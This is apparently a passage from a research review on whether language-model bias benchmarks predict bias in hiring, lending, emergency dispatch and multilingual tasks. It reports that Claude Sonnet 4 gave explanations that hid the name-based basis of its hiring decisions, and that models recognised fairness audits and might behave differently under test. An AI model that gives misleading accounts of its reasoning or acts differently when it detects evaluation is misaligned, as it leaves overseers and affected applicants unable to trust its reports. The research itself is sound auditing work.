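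Any guarantee of this form assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, so it cannot show that the supervisors' ratings used to define a good employee were accurate. It covers only the model's output, not whether a recruiter then accepts or ignores the recommendation. Whoever has to answer for the decision must still choose between calibration and equal error rates. The proofs also don't establish how large these problems are in practice. Lechner and colleagues' disastrous applicant pool and the small, well-behaved shifts for which Chen and colleagues' ceilings are tight are both theoretical cases. Only measurements at real sites can establish which is closer to a typical employer's applicants.

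## Whether bias benchmark scores predict behaviour in tasks

A bias benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which of several language models will show the least bias in a task. They better predict the pattern of one model's bias, such as which occupations it links to men, at least when the task closely resembles the benchmark. A buyer could easily confuse these two uses, because developers publish benchmark scores as a general measure of bias. For example, Google and Anthropic both tested their models on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, *Bias in Language Models*, 2024).

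### How researchers check a benchmark

In most studies of this question, researchers score a set of models on a benchmark and on a task, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation (*r*) of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie on a falling one, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that its linear relationship with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in task scores unexplained.

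The correlation between benchmark bias and task bias depends heavily on what researchers compare. They can compare models from different developers, as a buyer would, or many copies of one model altered to be more or less biased, as a developer might when trying to repair it. They can also compare a single model's scores for forty occupations. A high correlation in one of these comparisons doesn't imply a high correlation in another.

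### Word embeddings and fine-tuned models

Much of the early research on bias in language technology concerned word embeddings. Researchers tried to remove bias from embeddings because they believed this would make the applications built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this belief in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They knew of no earlier work that had done so.

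Their benchmark was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures how close words are to each other in an embedding. For each word *w*, such as "programmer", it calculates

association of *w* = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The WEAT score compares how strongly two sets of words, such as those about careers and those about family, are associated with men rather than women. It is the difference between the two sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the words. A high score means that the embedding places career words nearer to words for men and family words nearer to words for women.

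Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues varied the amount of bias in word embeddings in two ways. They removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or contradicted stereotypes, or they moved words closer together or further apart in a finished embedding. They then used the embeddings to build one application that identified which person a pronoun referred to, and others that detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured task bias as the difference between groups in recall (the true positive rate) or precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

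Across hundreds of models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between WEAT scores and task bias that held in all conditions. In the pronoun task, they found a moderate positive correlation for embeddings made with word2vec, but none for those made with fastText, another common algorithm. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when they had altered finished embeddings, but negative when they had edited the training text. A developer who edited the text and saw the WEAT score improve could therefore have made the detector less fair.

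The next generation of language models, such as BERT, learned by predicting missing words. Developers then *fine-tuned* them, that is, trained them further on examples of a particular task. The "bias transfer hypothesis", named by Steed and colleagues in 2022, is the idea that biases from the initial training reappear in the finished task. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 paper and most related work found that the hypothesis did not hold for fine-tuned models of this type. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and brings in new data, and both can alter its biases.

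Some early evidence pointed the other way. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained models to be less biased, replaced the final layer, and fine-tuned them for a new task without correcting for bias again. Some of the improvement remained in tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. This is compatible with the other results, because reducing a model's bias can help in later tasks even if a benchmark score can't predict how biased an arbitrary model will be.

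### Measuring the same bias twice

Some early failures may have come from badly matched tests. One WEAT word list measures whether an embedding links men to mathematics and women to the arts, while the pronoun task measures whether an application links doctors to men and secretaries to women. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings per condition, but took the WEAT words from the task's test data.

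With the original word lists, the correlation for the pronoun task was between −0.22 and 0.11. Matching the words raised it to between 0.83 and 0.91, and it was high for both word2vec and fastText. Matching barely helped for hate speech detection, where correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The pronoun task depends on which occupation goes with "he" or "she", which is almost exactly what WEAT measures, while hate speech detection requires interpreting a whole sentence.

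Even the high correlations are less useful to a buyer than they appear. Katô and Miyao used the task's occupation words both to alter the embeddings and to measure them, so their embeddings differed mainly in what both tests measured, while products from different vendors differ in many other ways. An embedding with a perfect WEAT score of zero also still produced biased results in the pronoun task, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

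The choice of test data also matters for newer models. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) examined models that predicted occupations from biographies and had gone through different treatments to reduce bias. Their internal measure was how easily gender could be recovered from a model's representations. It accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of task bias when calculated on the biographies, but 2.5% when calculated for the same models on sentences from WinoBias, a common benchmark for gender and occupation.

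Orgad and Belinkov also tested one kind of model on different versions of the biographies. In the original data, over 90% of the nurses were women, while the balanced versions had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in precision between men and women was 0.71 on the original data and −0.89 on one of the balanced versions. For the gap in true positive rates, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

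This is again an effect of base rates. Balancing the data changes how common nurses are among the men and among the women, which affects precision but not the true positive rate. A tester who looked only at precision could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether the data was balanced.

### Artificial tests against realistic writing

Lum and colleagues asked whether, among newer models that write text, the one with the best benchmark score also shows the least bias in use. They measured the association between gender and 40 occupations in seven models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

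They adapted three tests from existing benchmarks. One used WinoBias sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and compared how confidently the model took "he" and "she" to refer to the physician. The other two gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next.

For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and paragraphs for people learning English. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts per occupation for each task, and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64. Lum and colleagues classified each text as about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns.

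They used the same three measures for the artificial and realistic tests:

- *Neutrality* is the average size of the gap between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- *Skew* is the male share minus the female share, averaged over occupations, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.
- *Stereotype* is the average extent to which results favour the sex that already dominates the occupation.

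The same model can score very differently on different measures. A model that made everyone in the 20 mostly male occupations a man and everyone in the 20 mostly female occupations a woman would get the worst possible scores for neutrality and stereotype but a perfect score for skew.

Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one had the least bias on all three artificial tests. In the nine realistic comparisons (three measures in each of three tasks), it had the least bias only twice. A model picked at random from the three would have the least bias in three of the nine on average. Lum and colleagues describe the Flan-PaLM results as similar, and conclude that choosing a model by the artificial tests worked no better than chance.

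Three models from one family are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, especially as the nine comparisons are not independent. The models are also from 2023, and the researchers wrote the prompts rather than collecting them from real users. But the realistic tasks also agreed little with each other, even though the occupations and measures were the same, and this is harder to explain if fairness is built into the model. A vendor that replaced its artificial benchmark with a test on bedtime stories would still not know how biased the model's exercises for language learners would be.

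### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

If two benchmarks rank the same models differently, at most one can match the ranking in any particular task. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared three popular methods on five models. The first was BBQ. The second used a language model to grade answers to loaded questions, such as why men are so bad with children. The third changed the nationality or gender in a prompt and measured how much the emotional tone of the response changed. The researchers used the same list of nationalities throughout, so differences in coverage could not explain differences in the results.

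The models' rankings still varied widely from one measure to another. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ but second when a model graded the answers. For gender, Flan-T5 XL came first when a model graded the answers and last on emotional tone.

Some of the disagreement came from how the methods treat caution. In one BBQ item, a speaker brings a British and an Iranian friend to an event and says that the British one was rude to the guests. The expected answer to "Who is a rude guest?" is the British friend, but Llama replied that the question was not answerable and lost the point. The grading model's scores were also sometimes odd. Asked why men are obsessed with sport, Flan-T5 answered that they are competitive and scored 7 out of 10 for lack of bias. A Llama model gave a longer answer about historical and cultural factors and scored 5, perhaps because the answer repeated the word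 "obsession".

The comparison is small, and Berrayana and colleagues judged the agreement between rankings by eye. The grading model, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models under test. Even so, a vendor that can choose its method could probably find one that makes its product look good.

### The same bias before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple argued that earlier studies were wrong to suggest that a model's original biases hardly matter. Most of those studies looked at fine-tuning, whereas many businesses now adapt a model just by writing a prompt. Most also used different measures for the benchmark and the task, so Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for both. An occupation's *selection bias* is how often the model picks that occupation when a sentence contains a male pronoun, minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. If a model picks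 "carpenter" in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 40% of those with "she", the selection bias for carpenters is 40 percentage points.

The researchers tested four models on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias. In the "before" condition, the model continued a text. In the "after" condition, it answered a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, with or without a few worked examples in the prompt. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of results across 40 occupations and five runs.

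The correlation was 0.94 or higher in every model. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) told the models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny, and the correlation still never fell below 0.92. The pattern of bias also persisted after models were trained to follow instructions. In the two models that Sivakumar and colleagues checked before and after this training, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99.

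Transfer was less reliable for some other characteristics. On questions from BBQ, correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.79 for physical appearance, but fell as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

Some prompts reversed the pattern. When the researchers added statements that contradicted the stereotypes, such as that everyone in a mostly female occupation is a man, the correlation fell to −0.62 in Llama 3 8B and −0.80 in Llama 3 70B but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon 40B. A deployer's prompt can therefore reverse one model's bias while barely affecting another's, which a vendor could not have learned from the "before" scores.

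### Why rankings can change when patterns persist

Apple's correlations of 0.94 or more and Lum and colleagues' chance-level result can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose two models each have a gap between men and women in three occupations, with positive numbers favouring men.

| | Nurse | Teacher | Engineer | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, benchmark | −60 | −30 | +60 | 50 |
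| Model M, task | −12 | −6 | +12 | 10 |
| Model N, benchmark | −24 | −12 | +24 | 20 |
| Model N, task | −24 | −12 | +24 | 20 |

In each model, the correlation between benchmark and task bias across occupations is 1.0. But a buyer who chose the model with the better benchmark score would pick N, which has twice as much bias as M in the task. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so it can't show that M's bias is smaller in the task than on the benchmark while N's is unchanged.

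The figures from Apple show something similar, though less extreme. The averages below are in percentage points, and the prompt contained three worked examples.

| Model | Average bias before prompting | Average bias after prompting | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |

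The least biased model stayed in first place, and its average bias halved. But Llama 3 8B went from the most biased to the second least biased, even though its pattern across occupations hardly changed. (For prompts without examples, the paper prints identical results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, probably by mistake, so those figures are no use for comparing them.)

An employer could therefore use a benchmark to help decide which jobs to check first, but not which of two models to buy. Even the first use is unproven for hiring. Apple's two conditions used the same sentences and differed mainly in format, so the task was nearly the same as the benchmark. Lum and colleagues compared averages over occupations, so their results don't show whether each model's pattern carried over from the sentence fragments to the stories.

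### From an association to a decision

Most of these tasks involve writing or grammar, where an error such as misreading a pronoun does not lead to someone being refused a job. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the earlier research and examines decisions based on tables of data. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether models' associations affect their decisions, using Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with Santiago's upper class.

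The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones, with the rare names included to check that models were not simply reacting to unfamiliar names. It measured associations by having each model divide 100 points of probability among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. It measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing each applicant's name but not their qualifications.

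The table compares elite surnames with common ones. Decision effects are in standard deviations of the score, and the last column shows whether the study could establish that the effect was smaller than 0.10.

| Model | Extra points for high status | Effect on decisions | Shown to be under 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
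| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The two models with the strongest associations showed practically no effect on decisions. The largest effect in favour of elite surnames was still small and came from a model with one of the weakest associations.

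Across the eight models, X reports a correlation of 0.20 between association and decision effect. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The reported figure uses raw score differences, and using the standardised effects in the table reverses the sign, giving about −0.19. A finer analysis of 80 combinations of model and surname pair found a correlation of 0.07. Correlations are not very informative here, because nearly all the decision effects are close to zero and leave little variation to predict. The more useful finding is that a model can show a strong association with little or no effect on its decisions.

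The association test may also have prompted judgements that the models would not normally make. When X let them decline to infer anything from a surname, four of the eight declined every time. A benchmark that forces an answer can therefore detect a bias that users rarely encounter.

The models may still be biased despite this result. The applicants were artificial, and in the main test the models had explicit weights for each qualification, so a surname was unlikely to have much effect. Removing the weights produced no significant effect after correction for multiple tests, but audits that vary the prompt suggest that other prompts might. X planned to repeat the tests and try them in English, but cancelled these runs when the project exceeded its budget of a few dollars. Average scores can also miss disparities that appear only when an employer has a few places to fill.

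### Even behaviour with uneven representations

The opposite worry is that a model may pass a behavioural test while its internal representations remain biased. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such bias in three small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read statements by experts and by novices, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents expertise. They could then measure where any new user fell along this direction.

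The models answered 2,000 questions about 20 professions, with an added remark such as that the user was a woman or had a high income. The internal expertise score varied between groups more than the reading level of the answers did. The differences didn't follow a single stereotype. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to users who said they were White or Black than to Hispanic or Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. According to the caption of the main chart, there were no significant differences by gender or race, so the contrasts by race need caution. Reading level also differed by income, which an ordinary test of behaviour could detect.

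To check whether the representation affected decisions, Fuentes and Mueller had the models assess 111 résumés for an IT job and pushed the models' internal activity towards or away from expertise. The table gives the percentage of candidates each model would hire.

| Model | Pushed away from expertise | No change | Pushed towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
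| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So the representation can influence hiring, but when it was not artificially altered, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Any differences the names produced inside the models were too small or inconsistent to change the outcome. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score did not reliably predict that model's decisions.

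Fuentes and Mueller argue that testers should examine representations as well as behaviour, because a new prompt or further training might cause a hidden bias to affect behaviour. Their experiment shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in ordinary use. It also shows why even hiring rates can be weak evidence. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of candidates, which left little room to favour one group. Gemma 2 2B showed no disparity, even though it accepted only about half, which left plenty of room for one.

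## How measured bias changes with prompt, question format and language

A language model that treats Black and White applicants alike when given a simple prompt can favour one group by ten percentage points when the prompt also describes the employer. Rewording the question usually has a much smaller effect. Researchers can separate these effects by testing the same model and changing one feature of the request at a time, which comparisons between benchmarks rarely do.

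### How a correspondence audit of a language model works

In a traditional correspondence audit, researchers send fictitious applications to employers and count the replies. With a language model, they can submit the same application under dozens of names, because the model processes each request separately.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They then gave a model the job requirements, résumé and interview transcript, and had it rate the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). Since the versions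 had the same qualifications, any systematic difference in ratings had to come from the signs of race and sex.

The method works only if the model infers the intended race and sex from those signs. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. The eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

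The researchers then varied the request to one model, GPT-3.5. They reworded it four times, left out the interview, replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. The disparities changed only modestly, as the built-in view predicts.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models and found that GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9, the reverse of what Gaebler and colleagues had found. The models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap by sex. The two audits used different jobs and applications, and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5, so comparing them cannot show which difference led to the opposite results.

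### When the prompt describes a real employer

In 2023, prompting seemed to offer a simple remedy for such gaps. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a model write short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then varied the race and sex of the person in them. Adding a short instruction to the prompt not to let these characteristics influence the decision nearly removed the bias.

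In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this remedy still works with a more realistic prompt. They gave models 111 real information technology résumés, changed the candidate's name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate, yes or no. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The one from Tamkin and colleagues also warned against favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

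The gaps were small when the prompt contained little else. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also added a rule to interview only roughly the top 10% of candidates. The table shows the gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and written reasoning | The same, plus the "top 10%" rule |
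|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

(The Claude figures come from Claude Sonnet 4 in the first two columns and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the others, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone under the "top 10%" rule.)

Mistral Small, whose weights anyone can download, had the largest average gap, almost 12 points. With some individual instructions, the gap reached 15 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting them did not much change the size of the gaps, and a description of Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

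Part of the pattern may simply reflect how strict the models were. A name can change a decision only if the candidate is near the borderline, and the added details made the models stricter. Gemini accepted about 80% of candidates with the simple prompt, 49% with Meta's details, 87% when it also had to write out its reasoning, and 47% under the "top 10%" rule. Its gap was large only in the two conditions where it accepted about half the candidates.

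But strictness does not explain the whole difference between the prompts. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% when the prompt included details about Meta. If its preference for Black candidates had been constant and its judgements followed a normal distribution, the 11.6-point gap with Meta's details would imply a gap of about 6 points with the simple prompt, but the actual gap was 1.9 points. So the company details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as making it more visible.

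Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the models' explanations, so an employer reading them would not have noticed the bias. This was true even for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the name or pronouns. For one résumé with a military background, Claude recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams and gave the candidate's transferable skills as the reason. When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate and gave the lack of experience at a modern technology company as the reason.

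### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and sex by changing its internal states. They found a direction *u* in those states that represents race by comparing the model's average states for short texts about Black people and about White people, taken from Tamkin and colleagues. They found a direction for sex in the same way. The method is similar to the one Fuentes and Mueller used to find a direction for expertise.

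They then found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*, and moved every internal state *v* to that midpoint:

new *v* = *v* − (position of *v* along *u* − *b*) × *u*

For example, if the model's internal states average 2 along this direction for texts about Black people and 6 for texts about White people, the edit sets every state's value along the direction to 4 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every word while the model assessed résumés.

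The edit requires access to a model's internals, so it could be tested only on open models. The figures are gaps in percentage points, and positive ones favour Black candidates.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

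The average gap fell below 2.5 points in every setting tested, although some single combinations of model and instruction still had gaps of about 5. The edit worked even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard or Morehouse had led those linked to Georgetown or Emory by up to 7.6 points, and the edit cut the largest of these average gaps to about 2.

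This suggests that part of the cause lies in the model. Karvonen and Marks took the directions from short invented scenarios, yet removing them closed gaps that arose with different employers, instructions and signs of race. This would be hard to explain if each prompt created its own unrelated bias. But a model that cannot represent race cannot act on it for any reason, so the experiment shows that the gaps depend on a shared internal representation, not that the model has a fixed preference of a certain size. On the tendency view, the model contributes that representation and the prompt determines how much it affects the decision.

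As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and by about one point or less for the other three models. It also raised the share of candidates Gemma accepted with Meta's details from 54% to 67%.

### Forty thousand requests and no clear gap

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposed that audits disagree because they use different question formats. In his tests of charitable aid, 14 models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking claimants side by side.

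In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they presented each of 12 applications under 40 different names. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications.

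This gave 36 planned comparisons across three fields, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). At the usual 5% level, about two of these should look significant by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. No comparison was significant after the correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

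A study can also miss a disparity because it is too insensitive. One safeguard is a *planted control*, in which researchers insert a disparity of known size and check that their analysis detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, they estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

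Another safeguard is an *equivalence bound*, the largest effect still consistent with the data. If the bound is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand, researchers can conclude that any remaining effect is also smaller than that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions from Lukk's results. In hiring, the results ruled out an advantage for Black applicants above 0.084 rating points and a ranking penalty above 0.052 positions. The ranking result required extra data they decided to collect after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk had reported.

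Black applicants may still have a small advantage in hiring. They scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and the difference was positive in four of the five models.

Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, though the data are insufficient to establish which effect is larger. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the advantage of being first could create a difference between ethnic groups, because their surnames are not spread evenly over the alphabet.

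Rewording the prompt had almost no effect on the gap between applicants with Black and White names once Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. The effect had first appeared far larger because, with one alternative wording, applicants with Black names scored 0.42 points lower than those with White names. But in this part of the study, a flaw in the schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested only two rewordings, and only in hiring, so other wordings might still matter.

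These results are consistent with those of Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, without a company description or a "top 10%" rule. The newer models showed as little bias without any instruction against it, and while accepting only 56% of applicants. But the study did not test them with a real employer's prompt, which is where the earlier models failed.

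### Models that recognise the audit

Models can easily recognise an audit that puts four identical applications with different names side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. The models, answering in their own words, described 89% of these side-by-side comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. They also gave all four applicants the same rank every time.

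The ties may simply be the correct answer to four identical applications, rather than a sign that the models were hiding a preference because they recognised a test. When the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models tied all of these too, and again described 89% of them as tests of fairness. The ties don't show how a model would rank real applicants, who never have identical qualifications.

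Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons. Each list contained four applications of different quality, and they rotated the names so that every group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models described only 2% of these lists as tests of fairness.

The question format also affected this measurement. When the researchers offered the models several possible purposes, including a fairness test, the models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised lists. They also chose it for 74% of lists in which every name came from the same group, which suggests that the multiple-choice options had prompted the answer.

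### Job advertisements and emergency calls

A job advertisement is part of the context that an employer supplies. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. One set of advertisements used inclusive language, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

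| Advertisement | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| "Cultural fit" | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the "cultural fit" language penalises candidates who are not White, because their scores fell furthest. But White candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds of advertisement. An auditor who compares how far each group's scores fall when the wording changes will therefore reach a different verdict from one who compares the groups' scores for the job as advertised. The second comparison is closer to what applicants would experience.

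The wording of the advertisements also changed the gap between the sexes. Women scored 0.13 below men when the advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", but 0.42 above men when the words were ones such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The shifts are large, but the prompts stated each candidate's race or sex outright, which a résumé rarely does. The models were also assessing whether the job suited the candidate, so a low score might be a prediction that the candidate would dislike working there.

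Emergency calls show more clearly where a demographic detail can affect a decision. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign calls to one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised response. They wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. In the pairs about religion and race, only one call mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect, while the pairs about sex swapped a woman for a man.

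In the six pairs that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine pairs, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, the average was 0.207. All 34 cases in which a model's average priority changed by half a level or more came from these nine pairs.

The tendency view depends on regularities like this one, because a police force could use the type of call to predict where to look for disparities. Predicting their direction is harder. A sign that the person was Muslim raised the average priority of a call about a bag left at a subway station, but lowered it for a call about a man loitering near a monument. In English, describing a man who had followed the caller home as Black lowered the call's priority by an average of 0.22 levels.

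The figures may overstate bias. Adding a suspect's race also adds information that could help the police find him, and the study included no version with an equally specific but neutral detail, such as a green coat. It also had only five pairs of calls for each characteristic. But these weaknesses don't easily explain why there was almost no effect in the violent calls across all 11 models.

### The same test in another language

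Guey and colleagues found almost the same average change in priority in English (0.133 levels) and Mandarin (0.128), but the changes for individual characteristics differed more between the two languages.

| Detail varied | Average change in English | Average change in Mandarin | Correlation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious dress or name | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.56 |
| Sex | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.30 |
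| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.45 |

The measured effect of sex was about half as large in English as in Mandarin, and the effect of race was about half as large in Mandarin as in English, so an audit in only one language would have understated one of them. It's less clear that language itself caused these differences, because the Mandarin calls also had Chinese streets and institutions, and the researchers did not measure how much the results would change between two English versions of the same call.

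In hiring, the pattern of higher scores for women carried over to Japanese. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. All five models scored them higher, though the gap was not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Claude had converted the résumés from American ones, so the study is a better test of Japanese language and format than of Japanese careers.

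An instruction in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and sex reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Removing the name nearly eliminated the gap, but this was almost guaranteed because the male and female versions were identical without names. Removing names may achieve much less for real applicants. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the Texas applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained. Removing names can also cause refusals. GPT-4o refused 42% of the Japanese requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

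Comparisons of benchmark scores across languages need even more care. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten open models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. Each item compares a stereotyped sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 0.5 means the model rates both as equally likely, and a higher score means it leans towards the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language, with the lowest averages in Swahili (0.505) and Hindi (0.506).

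Kumar also reworded the English items to find out how much of this was noise. The rewording moved the average by about 0.008, which is the *noise floor*. The drop in Spanish was no larger than that, but the drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili clearly exceeded it.

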